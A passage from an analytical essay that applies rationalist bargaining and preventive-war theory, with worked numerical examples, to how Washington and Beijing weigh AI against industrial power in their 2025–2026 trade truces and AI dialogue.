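If Washington puts w at 0.8, it expects American bargaining power to reach 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. If Beijing puts w at 0.2, it expects American power to fall to 0.48, leaving China with 0.52. After each side subtracts 0.05 for the delay, Washington wants at least 0.67 today and Beijing at least 0.47. Those demands add up to 1.14, so no deal today can satisfy both.

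At least one government is mistaken, and perhaps both. If w is really 0.5, the United States will still have 0.6 at the later date and China 0.4. Each will have 0.12 less than it expected, in addition to what it lost through the delay.

Better measurement of today's balance would not help here, because American bargaining power today is 0.6 whatever the value of w. The disagreement blocks a deal when

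(w in Washington − w in Beijing) × (future US AI share − future US industrial share) > total cost of delay.

In this case the left side is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.10. The two governments could still reach a deal if their estimates of w differed by no more than 0.25. Their disagreement about w matters because the opposed trends make the American shares of AI and industry diverge. If both shares were rising to 0.8, the second bracket would be zero and the disagreement would have no effect.

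This is close to the explanation of war in the historian Geoffrey Blainey's *The Causes of War* (1973). Blainey thought that war usually follows a crisis that two sides cannot resolve because they have "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power" (quoted in Slantchev and Tarar, 2011, *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*). Kirkus Reviews (1973) highlighted the book's idea that war is a "dispute about measurements". On this view, fighting measures the two sides' relative power. Blainey found that decisive wars tended to lead to longer peace than indecisive ones, which fits the idea that decisive wars leave less doubt about who is stronger.

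Blainey thought governments had to estimate more than military strength. According to the Hoover Institution's review, his book identifies seven main factors, including the ability to apply force in the chosen zone of war, the likely behaviour of other countries, and each side's internal unity. Two governments could agree on every factor and still disagree about how to combine them. Frontier AI makes combining them harder because no past war shows how much weight to give it.

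Disagreement can also prevent a package deal. In the two-dispute example, suppose Beijing expected to keep 0.35 of the AI dispute by waiting, instead of 0.2. Waiting would then seem worth 0.35 + 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.45 to China, exactly what the first package offered, so Beijing would have no reason to sign. The larger exchange, worth 1.8 to China, would still be attractive. When governments have very different priorities, the gains from trading concessions can outweigh considerable misplaced optimism.

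If there is nothing to trade, the two governments could agree today that each will get whatever share its bargaining power later turns out to justify. Washington would expect 0.72 and Beijing 0.52, and both would avoid a long dispute. But they would need to agree now on how to measure w later. Benchmark scores and steel output measure the two countries' strengths, but not how much those strengths count in a negotiation.

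### Whether refusal should change the other side's mind

A government that sees its rival holding out might reasonably wonder whether the rival has information it lacks. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) uses this idea to argue that optimism on both sides cannot by itself cause a war between rational states. The paper illustrates the argument with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die in private and then decide whether to compete. If both agree, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

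A player who ignored the other's reasoning would compete with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob competes only with a 4 or better, Alice can at best tie with a 4, so she should decline, and so should Bob in her position. Once both decline with a 4, a 5 can at best tie, so they should decline with a 5 as well. If they compete only with a 6, they always tie and both lose the fee, so neither should ever compete, whatever the roll.

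The argument has some force when optimism is based on secret information. If Beijing refuses a deal that Washington considers generous, Washington should consider whether China has an unreleased AI model or more chips than expected. The argument is weaker when both governments have seen the same evidence and interpret it differently. Beijing's refusal then shows that it sets w low, which Washington may already know and think foolish.

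Fey and Ramsay extend their result to players who begin with different beliefs, so this reply is not enough by itself. More importantly, their model allows either side to secure a settlement alone. Slantchev and Tarar object that this lets a state impose peace on an opponent that strictly prefers war. A negotiated settlement needs the consent of both governments, so either one can keep a dispute open.

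Slantchev and Tarar also show how optimism can lead a rational state into conflict. A state that does not know its rival's strength can make a generous offer that any rival would accept, or a lower offer that only a weak rival would accept. If a strong rival would win a war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.5, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, the lower offer has the higher expected payoff when the chance of facing a strong rival is below one half. War occurs when the state makes the lower offer and the rival is strong. In a dispute unlikely to lead to war, the same gamble could produce another year of deadlock.

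Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, examine games in which either side can start a war alone. War in these games never requires both sides to be optimistic, and sometimes it does not happen even when both are. The possibility that one side is optimistic is enough to create some risk of war.

One government's mistake can also be enough to block a settlement in the AI example. If w is really 0.5 and Washington knows it, Washington expects 0.60. If Beijing is too optimistic and still expects 0.52, their demands after the cost of delay are 0.55 and 0.47. These add up to 1.02, which is more than 1, so there is still no deal.

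### Waiting to be proved right

In the arithmetic so far, the dispute ends at the later date, and each side collects what its power is worth. The economist Muhamet Yildiz showed that if the parties can instead keep bargaining after that date, and will stay as optimistic as they are now, they may settle immediately.

*Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz 2003) begins with two players dividing a dollar that loses value with each round of delay. Suppose it is worth 60 cents after one round and nothing after that. Each player is certain of making the offer in the second round, when the other would have to accept any offer. Each therefore expects to get 60 cents by waiting and won't accept less today. Their demands add up to $1.20, so they fail to agree in the first round.

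Now suppose there are four rounds, and the dollar is worth 100, 60, 36 and 21.6 cents in turn. Each player is always certain of making every remaining offer. The outcome follows from working backwards:

- In the third round, each expects to take the full 21.6 cents in the fourth. Together they want 43.2 cents when only 36 are available, so they would not agree.
- In the second round, each knows that failure means waiting until the fourth. Both would accept 21.6 cents, and 60 are available. Whoever makes the offer keeps 38.4 cents.
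- In the first round, each expects to make that second-round offer and to keep 38.4 cents. Together they want only 76.8 cents, so they agree at once.

The players are just as optimistic as before. They settle because each knows the other will still be making large demands later, so neither would gain much by waiting. Yildiz proves more generally that if both sides know they will remain optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately.

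In the AI example, the 0.72 that Washington forecasts is worth waiting for only if Beijing will eventually concede it. If Beijing will still put w at 0.2 at that point, it will refuse again, so Washington might prefer a modest deal now to a long series of refusals. But Yildiz notes that a party may wait, however stubborn its opponent is, if it expects to take something without the other's consent. Each country can develop AI under its own rules without an agreement, so persistent disagreement may do less to hasten a settlement in AI than in a dispute where neither side can get anything alone.

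Waiting is attractive to a side that expects the other to change its mind. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz models two players who learn from events as they bargain. Each believes it has the stronger position, so each expects events to show this. Washington might wait because it expects AI to transform weapons production and convince Beijing that w is high. Beijing might wait because it expects the returns from AI to disappoint and convince Washington that w is low.

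In the model, outside events decide who makes the offer in each round, and a side that makes more offers gets better terms. Suppose one side expects to make 60 per cent of the offers and the other expects to make 80 per cent, so their expectations add up to 140 per cent. Each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1 per cent. Both sides update their expectations by counting how many offers each has made so far.

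How long the two sides wait depends on how firmly they hold their initial beliefs. If each belief carries as much weight as five rounds of experience, a few new rounds can change it considerably, and Yildiz's equations imply that the two sides settle in the eighth round. If each belief carries as much weight as 50 rounds, neither side expects to persuade the other soon, so they settle in the first round.

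In the case with looser beliefs, the two sides are still far from agreeing about their strength when they settle. Their expectations add up to about 117 per cent, and by Yildiz's definition their disagreement would take more than 190 rounds to become negligible. They settle because learning has slowed, so neither side thinks another round of persuasion is worth the wait.

In a continuous version of the model, if the same disagreement would halve in two years and delay reduces the value of a settlement by 5 per cent a year, the two sides settle after roughly one and a half to two years. They settle at once if the disagreement would take eight years or more to halve, and with hardly any delay if it would vanish almost immediately. Delays are longest between these extremes, when each side expects to win the argument soon but not immediately.

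On this logic, evidence can delay a settlement while both sides are waiting for it and speed one up after it arrives. A joint test of military AI might help if the governments held it before negotiating. If they scheduled it for two years later, each might refuse to sign until then because it expected the results to support its position.

Frontier AI also complicates the model's assumption that learning slows steadily. Each new generation of AI systems could provide a burst of evidence about how much AI matters. Yildiz shows that parties who know learning will begin only in the distant future may agree well before it starts, even though they would refuse once it had begun. The best time to settle could therefore be long before an expected breakthrough or after its effects are clear.

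The timing also depends on how long an advantage is likely to last. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* finds that optimistic parties delay if they expect bargaining power to become more durable. The lag between American and Chinese models has changed direction within months, so a lead today may not be worth much in a long negotiation. A government that expects to win a more lasting lead later has a reason to wait. The same effect can produce deadlock before an election, because the winner will have years to use its power, while the incumbent may have only months.

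A firm deadline limits delay but can encourage parties to use all the time available. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2011) reports that optimistic parties facing a nearby deadline tend to settle in the last period before it.

### Do governments reason this way?

These models assume that governments compare a deal today with a forecast of a later one, but there is good reason to doubt that they always do. In *Explaining the Irrationality of War*, the sociologist Michael Mann questions whether leaders are strictly rational when they decide to go to war. The Roman Senate debated such decisions at length, but senators concentrated on the expected profits and ignored how many people would die. They usually approved a war unless a jealous senator wanted to deny a rival the command. A modern government could similarly reject a trade deal because of an election or a quarrel between ministries,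 without considering long-run power.

The objection is weaker against the two-dispute example than against Yildiz's model of learning. A government needs little theory to refuse a deal now if it expects a better one later. In Yildiz's model, a government waits in order to persuade its rival, so it must predict how the rival will interpret future events and how soon the rival will give in.

Yildiz replies that the strategies in the model are simple, since they depend only on how many offers each side has made. He also considers players who are sure to act rationally only for a certain number of rounds. Their payoffs must be close to the model's prediction, but how close depends on their patience. If the good loses 1 per cent of its value with each round of delay and the players are sure of each other's rationality for ten rounds, the result guarantees only that each payoff lies within about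 0.90 of the prediction, when the whole good is worth 1. That rules out almost nothing, and the model predicts the longest delays for patient players.

The evidence on optimism in other kinds of bargaining is also mixed. Many economists have blamed optimism for strikes and lawsuits that both sides could have avoided. But Yildiz cites work by Henry Farber and Max Bazerman, who concluded that optimism could not explain how often unions and employers settled before arbitration.

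Diplomatic history provides the best evidence that governments sometimes reason this way. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, because a state that cheats can expect retaliation for years. But it also raises the value of good terms, so states hold out longer for them.

One of Fearon's cases is the early Cold War arms race. In a June 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He added that America's greater military potential gave the United States its maximum bargaining power, "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles knew that the arms race was expensive but thought the United States could bear the cost longer than the Soviet bloc could.

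The forecast was right about the Soviet economy in the very long run, but it was a poor guide to when the United States would get better terms. By the time the two countries signed their first agreement limiting strategic arms, in 1972, the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. The negotiations also resembled a dispute about w. Satellites had largely solved the problem of checking compliance, and according to Fearon, the main obstacles included which missiles to count and what relative limits to set.

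Trade negotiators have behaved much as the models of delay predict. In the Kennedy Round of world trade talks, self-imposed deadlines had little effect. Negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American government's negotiating authority expired. In the later Uruguay Round, even deadlines set by Congress passed without agreement, because the United States and the European Community were each waiting for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

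Fearon warns against drawing strong conclusions from cases like these, because governments tend to negotiate seriously only when they think they can enforce an agreement. A sample of actual negotiations will therefore make bargaining over terms seem the main problem and enforcement a minor one.

A government that is waiting for better terms is also hard to distinguish from one that wants no agreement. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista studied the same arms talks as Fearon and concluded that most American officials preferred an unrestricted arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. Only an offer based on the future balance of power would reveal the difference, and rivals seldom make one. Private documents like the Dulles memo are therefore usually better evidence than what governments do in negotiations.

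## What Washington and Beijing appear to expect from time

Neither government has published anything about today's rivalry as candid as the Dulles memo, so outsiders have to infer what Washington and Beijing expect from delay. The best evidence is official plans and what leaders tell their own officials, though governments have reason to sound more confident than they are. Their actions are harder to fake but usually have more than one explanation. Outside analysts rely on these same statements and actions, so their conclusions are no more reliable than that evidence.

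### Chris Miller on the two bets

In the Financial Times article *The China-US tech truce is fragile* (June 2026), the historian Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, argues that neither government thinks the technology war is over, so each must want the current truce because it gives it time. In his view, Beijing expects its lead in advanced manufacturing to keep growing, while Washington seems to be betting that AI will greatly increase American power.

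Miller thinks Beijing has good reason for its confidence. China is already winning in batteries and cars. The United States is paying for new sources of critical minerals, but these will take time to start producing. American industry also depends more and more on China for simpler chips. Europe is putting up trade barriers, but Beijing showed in 2025 that it could disrupt European factories by restricting exports of magnets made from rare earths, a group of metals that China dominates.

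The evidence about AI is less direct, and most of it has another possible explanation.

| What happened | How it supports the argument | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, which Trump was keen to sell | Xi is not worried about access to computing power | Beijing wants Chinese chipmakers to get the orders |
| China spends disproportionately on advanced manufacturing instead of AI data centres | Its leaders put industrial output first | Data centres are less useful without enough advanced chips |
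| Disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz struck Beijing more than Anthropic's Mythos model did | Its leaders care more about physical supplies | A shortage today gets attention before a danger tomorrow |
| The White House began debating AI regulation after Mythos | Washington thinks AI is extremely powerful | Fear of AI is different from expecting to gain by it |
| Washington ordered $9 billion of AI chips for its spy agencies | Washington expects AI to add to its power | The agencies may simply need more computing power for existing work |

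Much of the case that Beijing is indifferent to AI rests on Chinese companies' small orders of H200 chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent offered a different explanation in November, saying the companies were trying to build their own chip industry, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expected computing power to decide the contest in the 2030s might well turn down American chips today. It would still be trying to gain time, but to strengthen its position in AI as well as in industry.

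### What Chinese leaders have told their own officials

The nearest Chinese equivalent to the Dulles memo is Xi's 2023 speech to new members of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Xi told them that Western countries were increasingly mired in difficulties and contrasted "the rise of the East" with "the decline of the West". The party journal *Qiushi* published the speech in January 2025. In *Occidental Fall*, Czin and Matthias (2026) call it the most authoritative public statement of the leadership's view that the West is declining.

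The speech is good evidence because Xi was addressing insiders, but he was also trying to motivate them, and the party later chose to publish it. He compared political systems, contrasting order in China with chaos in the West, and did not compare industry with AI. The speech therefore supports the view that Beijing thinks time is on its side, but it doesn't show that Beijing expects to gain mainly through industry.

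Events seem to have little effect on this belief. When Xi spoke, China was recovering from the sudden end of its zero-Covid policy, the American economy was growing strongly, and OpenAI had just released ChatGPT. Czin and Matthias find that Chinese commentators treat both American activism abroad and American withdrawal as signs of decline. If Chinese leaders think the same way, Washington has little to gain by waiting for progress in AI to change their minds.

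The party's proposals for its 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) are better evidence of an industrial bet. The leadership adopted them in October 2025 and put a modern industrial system first among the plan's tasks, ahead of self-reliance in science and technology. But it also called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and for using AI throughout the economy. Chinese leaders evidently don't see industry and AI as alternatives. If they expect most of the benefit of AI to come from using it in factories, they may value it highly and still think a lead of several months is unimportant.

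Czin and Matthias also notice a new confidence in the proposals. The leadership wrote of gaining "strategic initiative in fierce international competition", which the documents for the previous plan did not emphasize.

Hass (2026), in *China's Great Power Vision Comes into Focus*, draws the strongest conclusion about waiting. He thinks Beijing sees the United States as declining but dangerous and is content to accumulate power patiently instead of confronting it. He quotes a description of a "strategic stalemate" between the two countries by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. CICIR attributes the stalemate partly to China's economic and technological progress from 2021 to 2025, and Hass adds that Chinese commentators cite continuing economic interdependence.

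"Stalemate" is a more cautious word than "rise". CICIR says the gap has narrowed and that the United States still has significant overall strength. This does not imply that China will get better terms next year than this year, though a reader could easily infer that from the narrowing gap.

Czin and Matthias wrote in February 2026 that Chinese newspapers had referred to American decline much more often over the previous year. Later in 2026, Hass reported that such references had dropped sharply in official outlets. He suggests that Beijing may want to avoid provoking Trump while American policy is moving in a direction it likes.

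That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because any talk of decline counts as evidence that Beijing believes in it, and silence can be explained as tact. Word counts are a poor guide to belief anyway. Academic journals were already using the phrases less often when Xi gave his speech.

Views within Beijing also differ, though the disagreement is harder to see than in Washington. According to Hass, most Chinese observers agree that the United States is in relative decline but debate how fast. Wang Jisi, a prominent scholar at Peking University, sees both continuing decline and continuing resilience. Foreign Ministry officials said in 2024 that China would not gamble on the United States losing. Czin and Matthias point out that this leaves open whether the officials expect it to lose.

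### What American officials have said about AI

The main official American statement is *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. In it, the administration describes a race for global dominance in AI and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Since a race can be lost, the plan is better evidence of how important Washington considers AI than of who it expects to win.

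Trump's position in September 2026 was closer to that of a rising state holding out for better terms. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he agreed with Xi on a system of AI alerts but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

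These remarks show that both men value the lead, but not that they expect it to grow. A government that feared losing its lead soon would resist limits just as firmly. Bessent came closest to a view about the trend when he said on television that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. The administration was under pressure over chip sales at the time, so he had reason to sound reassuring.

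Other Americans are less confident that time favors the United States. At the start of Trump's second term, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the period of sole American dominance an anomaly and said the world again had several great powers, including China. Czin and Matthias quote this remark and a very similar one by China's minister of state security. They also cite a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace poll in which most American respondents thought their country was losing relative power, and nearly two-thirds thought China already matched or exceeded it in global influence.

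### From the 2025 truce to the Shenzhen meeting

In October 2025 Beijing showed its strength by announcing sweeping controls on rare-earth exports, after the US Commerce Department had extended its own restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms it had blacklisted. Czin and Matthias see this as a change from defence to offence, after years in which Beijing had mostly complained about American controls and built up the means to retaliate.

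Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the new rare-earth curbs for a year and resumed buying soybeans. The United States cut tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and, according to the American fact sheet quoted by Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter, kept its heavier tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026. The Star's *Trump-Xi 'amazing' summit brings tactical truce, not major reset* (2025) notes that the talks left out the complaints Trump had used to justify the tariffs in April: China's industrial policies, excess factory capacity and reliance on exports.

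Washington then took steps to protect the truce. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration held back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting it. Trump went on to approve H200 sales in December.

The two leaders met again in Beijing in May 2026. They agreed to set up a Board of Trade, through which each country would cut tariffs on some of the other's goods, and adopted the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability". AI and chips received surprisingly little attention, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Rare earths didn't feature publicly, but Heidi Crebo-Rediker said at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) media briefing that they loomed over the meetings because the truce was due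 to expire in November.

Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September, and the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027. When Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, they did not announce another extension. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but they gave no details or timetable. A new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect the same day.

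China has been slow to meet its commitments. According to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), it is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said China had learned to fulfil its promises step by step. This keeps some leverage in reserve in case Washington gets tougher.

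Two governments would behave roughly this way if each expected to gain on a different dimension. The United States has kept its controls on the most advanced chips throughout, and China has kept its industrial policy out of the negotiations. But slow delivery is also consistent with distrust alone, and Shen's explanation sounds more like distrust than a forecast of growing strength.

### The AI dialogue

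The two governments have wanted different things from AI talks since the first ones in 2024. The American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes this difference more mildly. Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

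Carnegie mentions a possible "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. It notes that the idea was rejected in 2024 and argues for rejecting it again. China's interest in lifting the controls also counts against the view that Beijing isn't worried about computing power. Beijing later refused the H200, which may mean that it changed its mind, or that it wanted the best chips and the machines to make them rather than Nvidia's second-best product.

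After the May summit, only Beijing announced a new AI dialogue at first. The two sides held the first session in September, as part of their eighth round of trade talks (Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, during Xi's visit, they formally agreed to establish the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next round was set for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

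Washington and Beijing still describe the arrangement differently. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had chosen to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese Foreign Ministry continued to call it artificial intelligence.

In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, set out a possible agenda for the US-China AI talks in November. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations had said that the two sides had very little time in September, so they left the specifics for the next round. They could start by agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then need to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side failed to report.

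Public statements had not settled any of this by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no announced date for the talks, no staff for the channel and no definition of a reportable incident. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models.

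It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but five days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion column on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the round as scheduled for November. By early December there was no public report of a separate meeting or of agreed rules for the incident channel.

Bessent reported the one new result, saying after Shenzhen that both leaders had agreed humans should be involved in any major military operation. Xinhua's account is less specific, quoting Xi only on the need to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control.

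Neither an alert channel nor a principle about human involvement limits how capable either country's models become, so a government that wants to keep its lead can accept them as easily as one that wants to catch up. The slow progress therefore fits an American decision to wait on AI rules, but it would look much the same if neither side had yet worked out what it wanted.

### Repairing weaknesses

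Both governments are also trying to gain where they are weak, so it is too simple to say that one is betting on industry and the other on AI. Beijing cares enough about AI to have blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a popular AI application with Chinese founders. It is also reportedly holding leading researchers' passports to stop them from travelling without permission. Quartz (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. That month Xi presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI and criticised countries that put their own security above that of others, which observers took as a reference to American chip controls. Twenty-nine countries signed up to a new AI organisation based in Shanghai.

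Washington started a tariff war largely over manufacturing, which suggests it doesn't think only AI matters. It is also trying to replace Chinese minerals. Phenomenal World (2026) argues that even the US government's money and legal powers can't do this quickly, because China spent decades training engineers and building up production.

The truce therefore gives each government time to catch up as well as to pull ahead. If both caught up, the trends would be less sharply opposed and their disagreement about AI would matter less. In the earlier example, their estimates of the weight on AI differed by 0.6, so the disagreement was worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while the total loss from delay was 0.10. If they expected American shares of 0.7 in AI and 0.5 in industry, instead of 0.8 and 0.4, the disagreement would be worth only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and a slightly larger loss from delay would make a deal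 possible.

American chip policy has not followed a steady forecast either. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that the administration may be giving up a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. A government sure that AI would decide the contest would be unlikely to sell powerful AI chips to its rival. Washington became stricter in November 2026, after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and an ally of Trump, resigned amid a scandal. The scandal seems a more likely cause than any new estimate of AI's value.

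The administration is divided as well. The Australian Financial Review's *The Trump-Xi Truce Shows Who Really Holds the Leverage* (2025) describes a deal-making president who routinely overrules his hawkish advisers. Members of Congress from both parties want a harder line, and one senator has introduced a bill to end China's normal trade status. Policymakers in Washington may therefore not share a single expectation of what time will bring.

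### Why the truces are so short

The original truce lasted a year, and the September extension added only two months. Mutual confidence is a poor explanation for such a short extension. Each side has only suspended measures that hurt the other, and nothing has been divided permanently, so two governments that both expected to grow stronger in peace should have preferred a longer truce. Two months also wouldn't give either side much time to improve its position. If one side's bargaining power were rising by 0.05 a year, it would gain less than 0.01 by the new expiry date.

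Mutual vulnerability better explains why there is a truce at all. Teer (2025) argues in *Tech War 2.0* that China's sharp cuts to mineral exports forced Washington to bargain over controls it had previously called non-negotiable. China is vulnerable too, because its growth depends increasingly on exports, as Hass notes, and other countries may respond with trade barriers. It also still needs foreign technology. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considers the new institutions for dealing with these vulnerabilities one of the May summit's profound achievements.

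A short truce also preserves each side's ability to threaten the other. If Beijing suspended its rare-earth controls for ten years, Washington would have time to find other suppliers and less reason to be careful in the meantime. The evidence for this explanation is stronger on the American side, because Washington visibly gave up planned measures, whereas Beijing has more often described its restraint as patience.

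Domestic politics helps explain the dates. The original truce would have expired a week after the American midterm elections, and the extended one expires a week after the new Congress convenes. An analyst quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) said Trump would like Chinese farm purchases to show voters after his party's losses. Frequent summits also encourage short extensions, because each extension gives the leaders something to announce at the next meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where analysts expect them to extend the truce again.

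Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted by AsiaOne, thinks Xi's aim all along was to drag things out and keep talking. If so, Beijing should welcome a truce of several years. If either government offered one, that would be better evidence of its confidence in the future than anything its leaders have said in public.

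## When both sides fear waiting

Suppose each government focuses mostly on the source of power in which it is losing ground, so that Washington worries about Chinese factories and Beijing about American AI. As before, both expect the American share of AI to rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and the American share of industry to fall from 0.6 to 0.4. Washington now sets w, the weight on AI, to 0.2, and Beijing sets it to 0.8. Washington therefore expects American bargaining power to fall from 0.60 to 0.48, and Beijing expects its own to fall from 0.40 to 0.28.

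Those expectations add up to 0.76. With 0.05 subtracted from each for delay, Washington would accept anything above 0.43 today and Beijing anything above 0.23. Both would therefore prefer a binding deal to waiting if it gave the United States any share between 0.43 and 0.77, including today's 0.60. When both governments were optimistic, their demands added up to 1.14 and no deal was possible.

Neither government would want to admit its fear, though. If Beijing knew that Washington would settle for 0.43, it would have little reason to offer 0.60. Both governments may therefore sound as confident as they would if they were optimistic.

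A bigger obstacle is that neither government can be held to a deal. Washington would expect China to demand new terms once Chinese factories had pulled further ahead, and Beijing would expect the same of the United States once American AI had. In the standard model, only the declining state has a motive for preventive action, but here both governments have one because each thinks it is the declining state.

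### When both act

Suppose the United States can restrict trade and investment enough to keep its industrial share at 0.6, and China can use sabotage or mineral controls to keep the American AI share at 0.6. Either policy directly reduces the payoff of the government that adopts it by 0.05. The table shows the payoff each government expects, then the payoffs if w is actually 0.5.

| | US, by Washington's forecast | China, by Beijing's forecast | US, if w is 0.5 | China, if w is 0.5 |
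|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Only the United States acts | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Only China acts | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Both act | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

If w is 0.5, this is another prisoner's dilemma, and when both act, each ends up 0.05 worse off than if neither had. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI similarly. In a single round, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition often makes cooperation easier. Root also finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could give both countries a reason to cooperate.

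Pessimism makes cooperation harder than in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. By their own forecasts, both governments do better if both sabotage than if neither does, 0.55 to 0.48 for Washington and 0.35 to 0.28 for Beijing. A promise not to sabotage each other would therefore appeal to neither, even if both were sure to keep it. Each would also want the agreement to protect its share. A guaranteed 60–40 division would do that, and both would prefer it to mutual sabotage.

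### Slow shifts that add up

The political scientist Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that even a slow shift in power can cause war if it lasts long enough. Powell's condition for war can understate this risk because it compares one period with the next.

Suppose the whole stream of future benefits is worth 1 and war would destroy a tenth of it. The rising state's chance of winning increases from 0.3 to 0.6 over ten years, or three percentage points a year. Each year adds 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027 to what it could expect to win by fighting. That is well below the 0.1 that war would destroy, so no single year meets Powell's condition.

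But the rising state can also wait the full ten years and then fight. If both states value each year's benefits at 98 per cent of the previous year's, that option is worth

0.98¹⁰ × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.44

to the rising state today. It can give away everything in the meantime, but it cannot credibly promise to end up with less than 0.44. Peace is therefore worth at most 0.56 to the declining state, which could get 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 by fighting immediately. If the two states valued each year at only 95 per cent of the one before, the rising state's best option of this kind would be worth about 0.32. The declining state could then get up to 0.68 from peace, and there would be no need for war.

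War can also come after a delay. If the rising state's chance of winning stays at 0.3 for five years before it starts to climb, both states do better by sharing the benefits for those five years, and the declining state attacks when the chance starts to climb. A long peace during a rival's rise is therefore only weak evidence that the peace will last.

As with sudden shifts, the more destructive a conflict would be, the harder it is to justify. Between nuclear powers, Krainin's result is therefore more useful for explaining tariffs, export controls and sabotage than open war. A government might tolerate its rival's growth for years and then impose severe restrictions in a year when nothing dramatic happened.

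### Shifts that a government chooses

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that power shifts large and fast enough to cause war almost always come from a government's decision to build a new weapon, rather than from economic growth, which shifts power without any single decision. Political Violence at a Glance illustrates the difference with Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. Both were growing quickly, but neither built a powerful military or acquired nuclear weapons, and the United States never treated their growth as a security threat. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would have transformed its position.

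A weapons programme takes time to produce weapons, so a rival that sees the programme can attack before the weapons are ready. A government that knows this has no reason to start one. If the investment is fully visible, the threat of war prevents the shift in power without a war. War requires some uncertainty about whether the other side is investing.

A simplified version of the argument shows the effect of uncertainty. Suppose a programme would cost a government 0.05 and raise its bargaining power by 0.3. Its rival can destroy any programme by attacking, at a cost of 0.1. If the rival can see the programme, it will attack, so the government does not start one.

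If the rival can't see whether the government has started a programme, neither side has a single best policy. The government wouldn't start one if it were certain of an attack, so the rival would have nothing to attack. If it were certain the rival would hold back, it would start one. In equilibrium, the government starts a programme one time in three and the rival attacks five times in six, so two-thirds of attacks hit a country with no programme.

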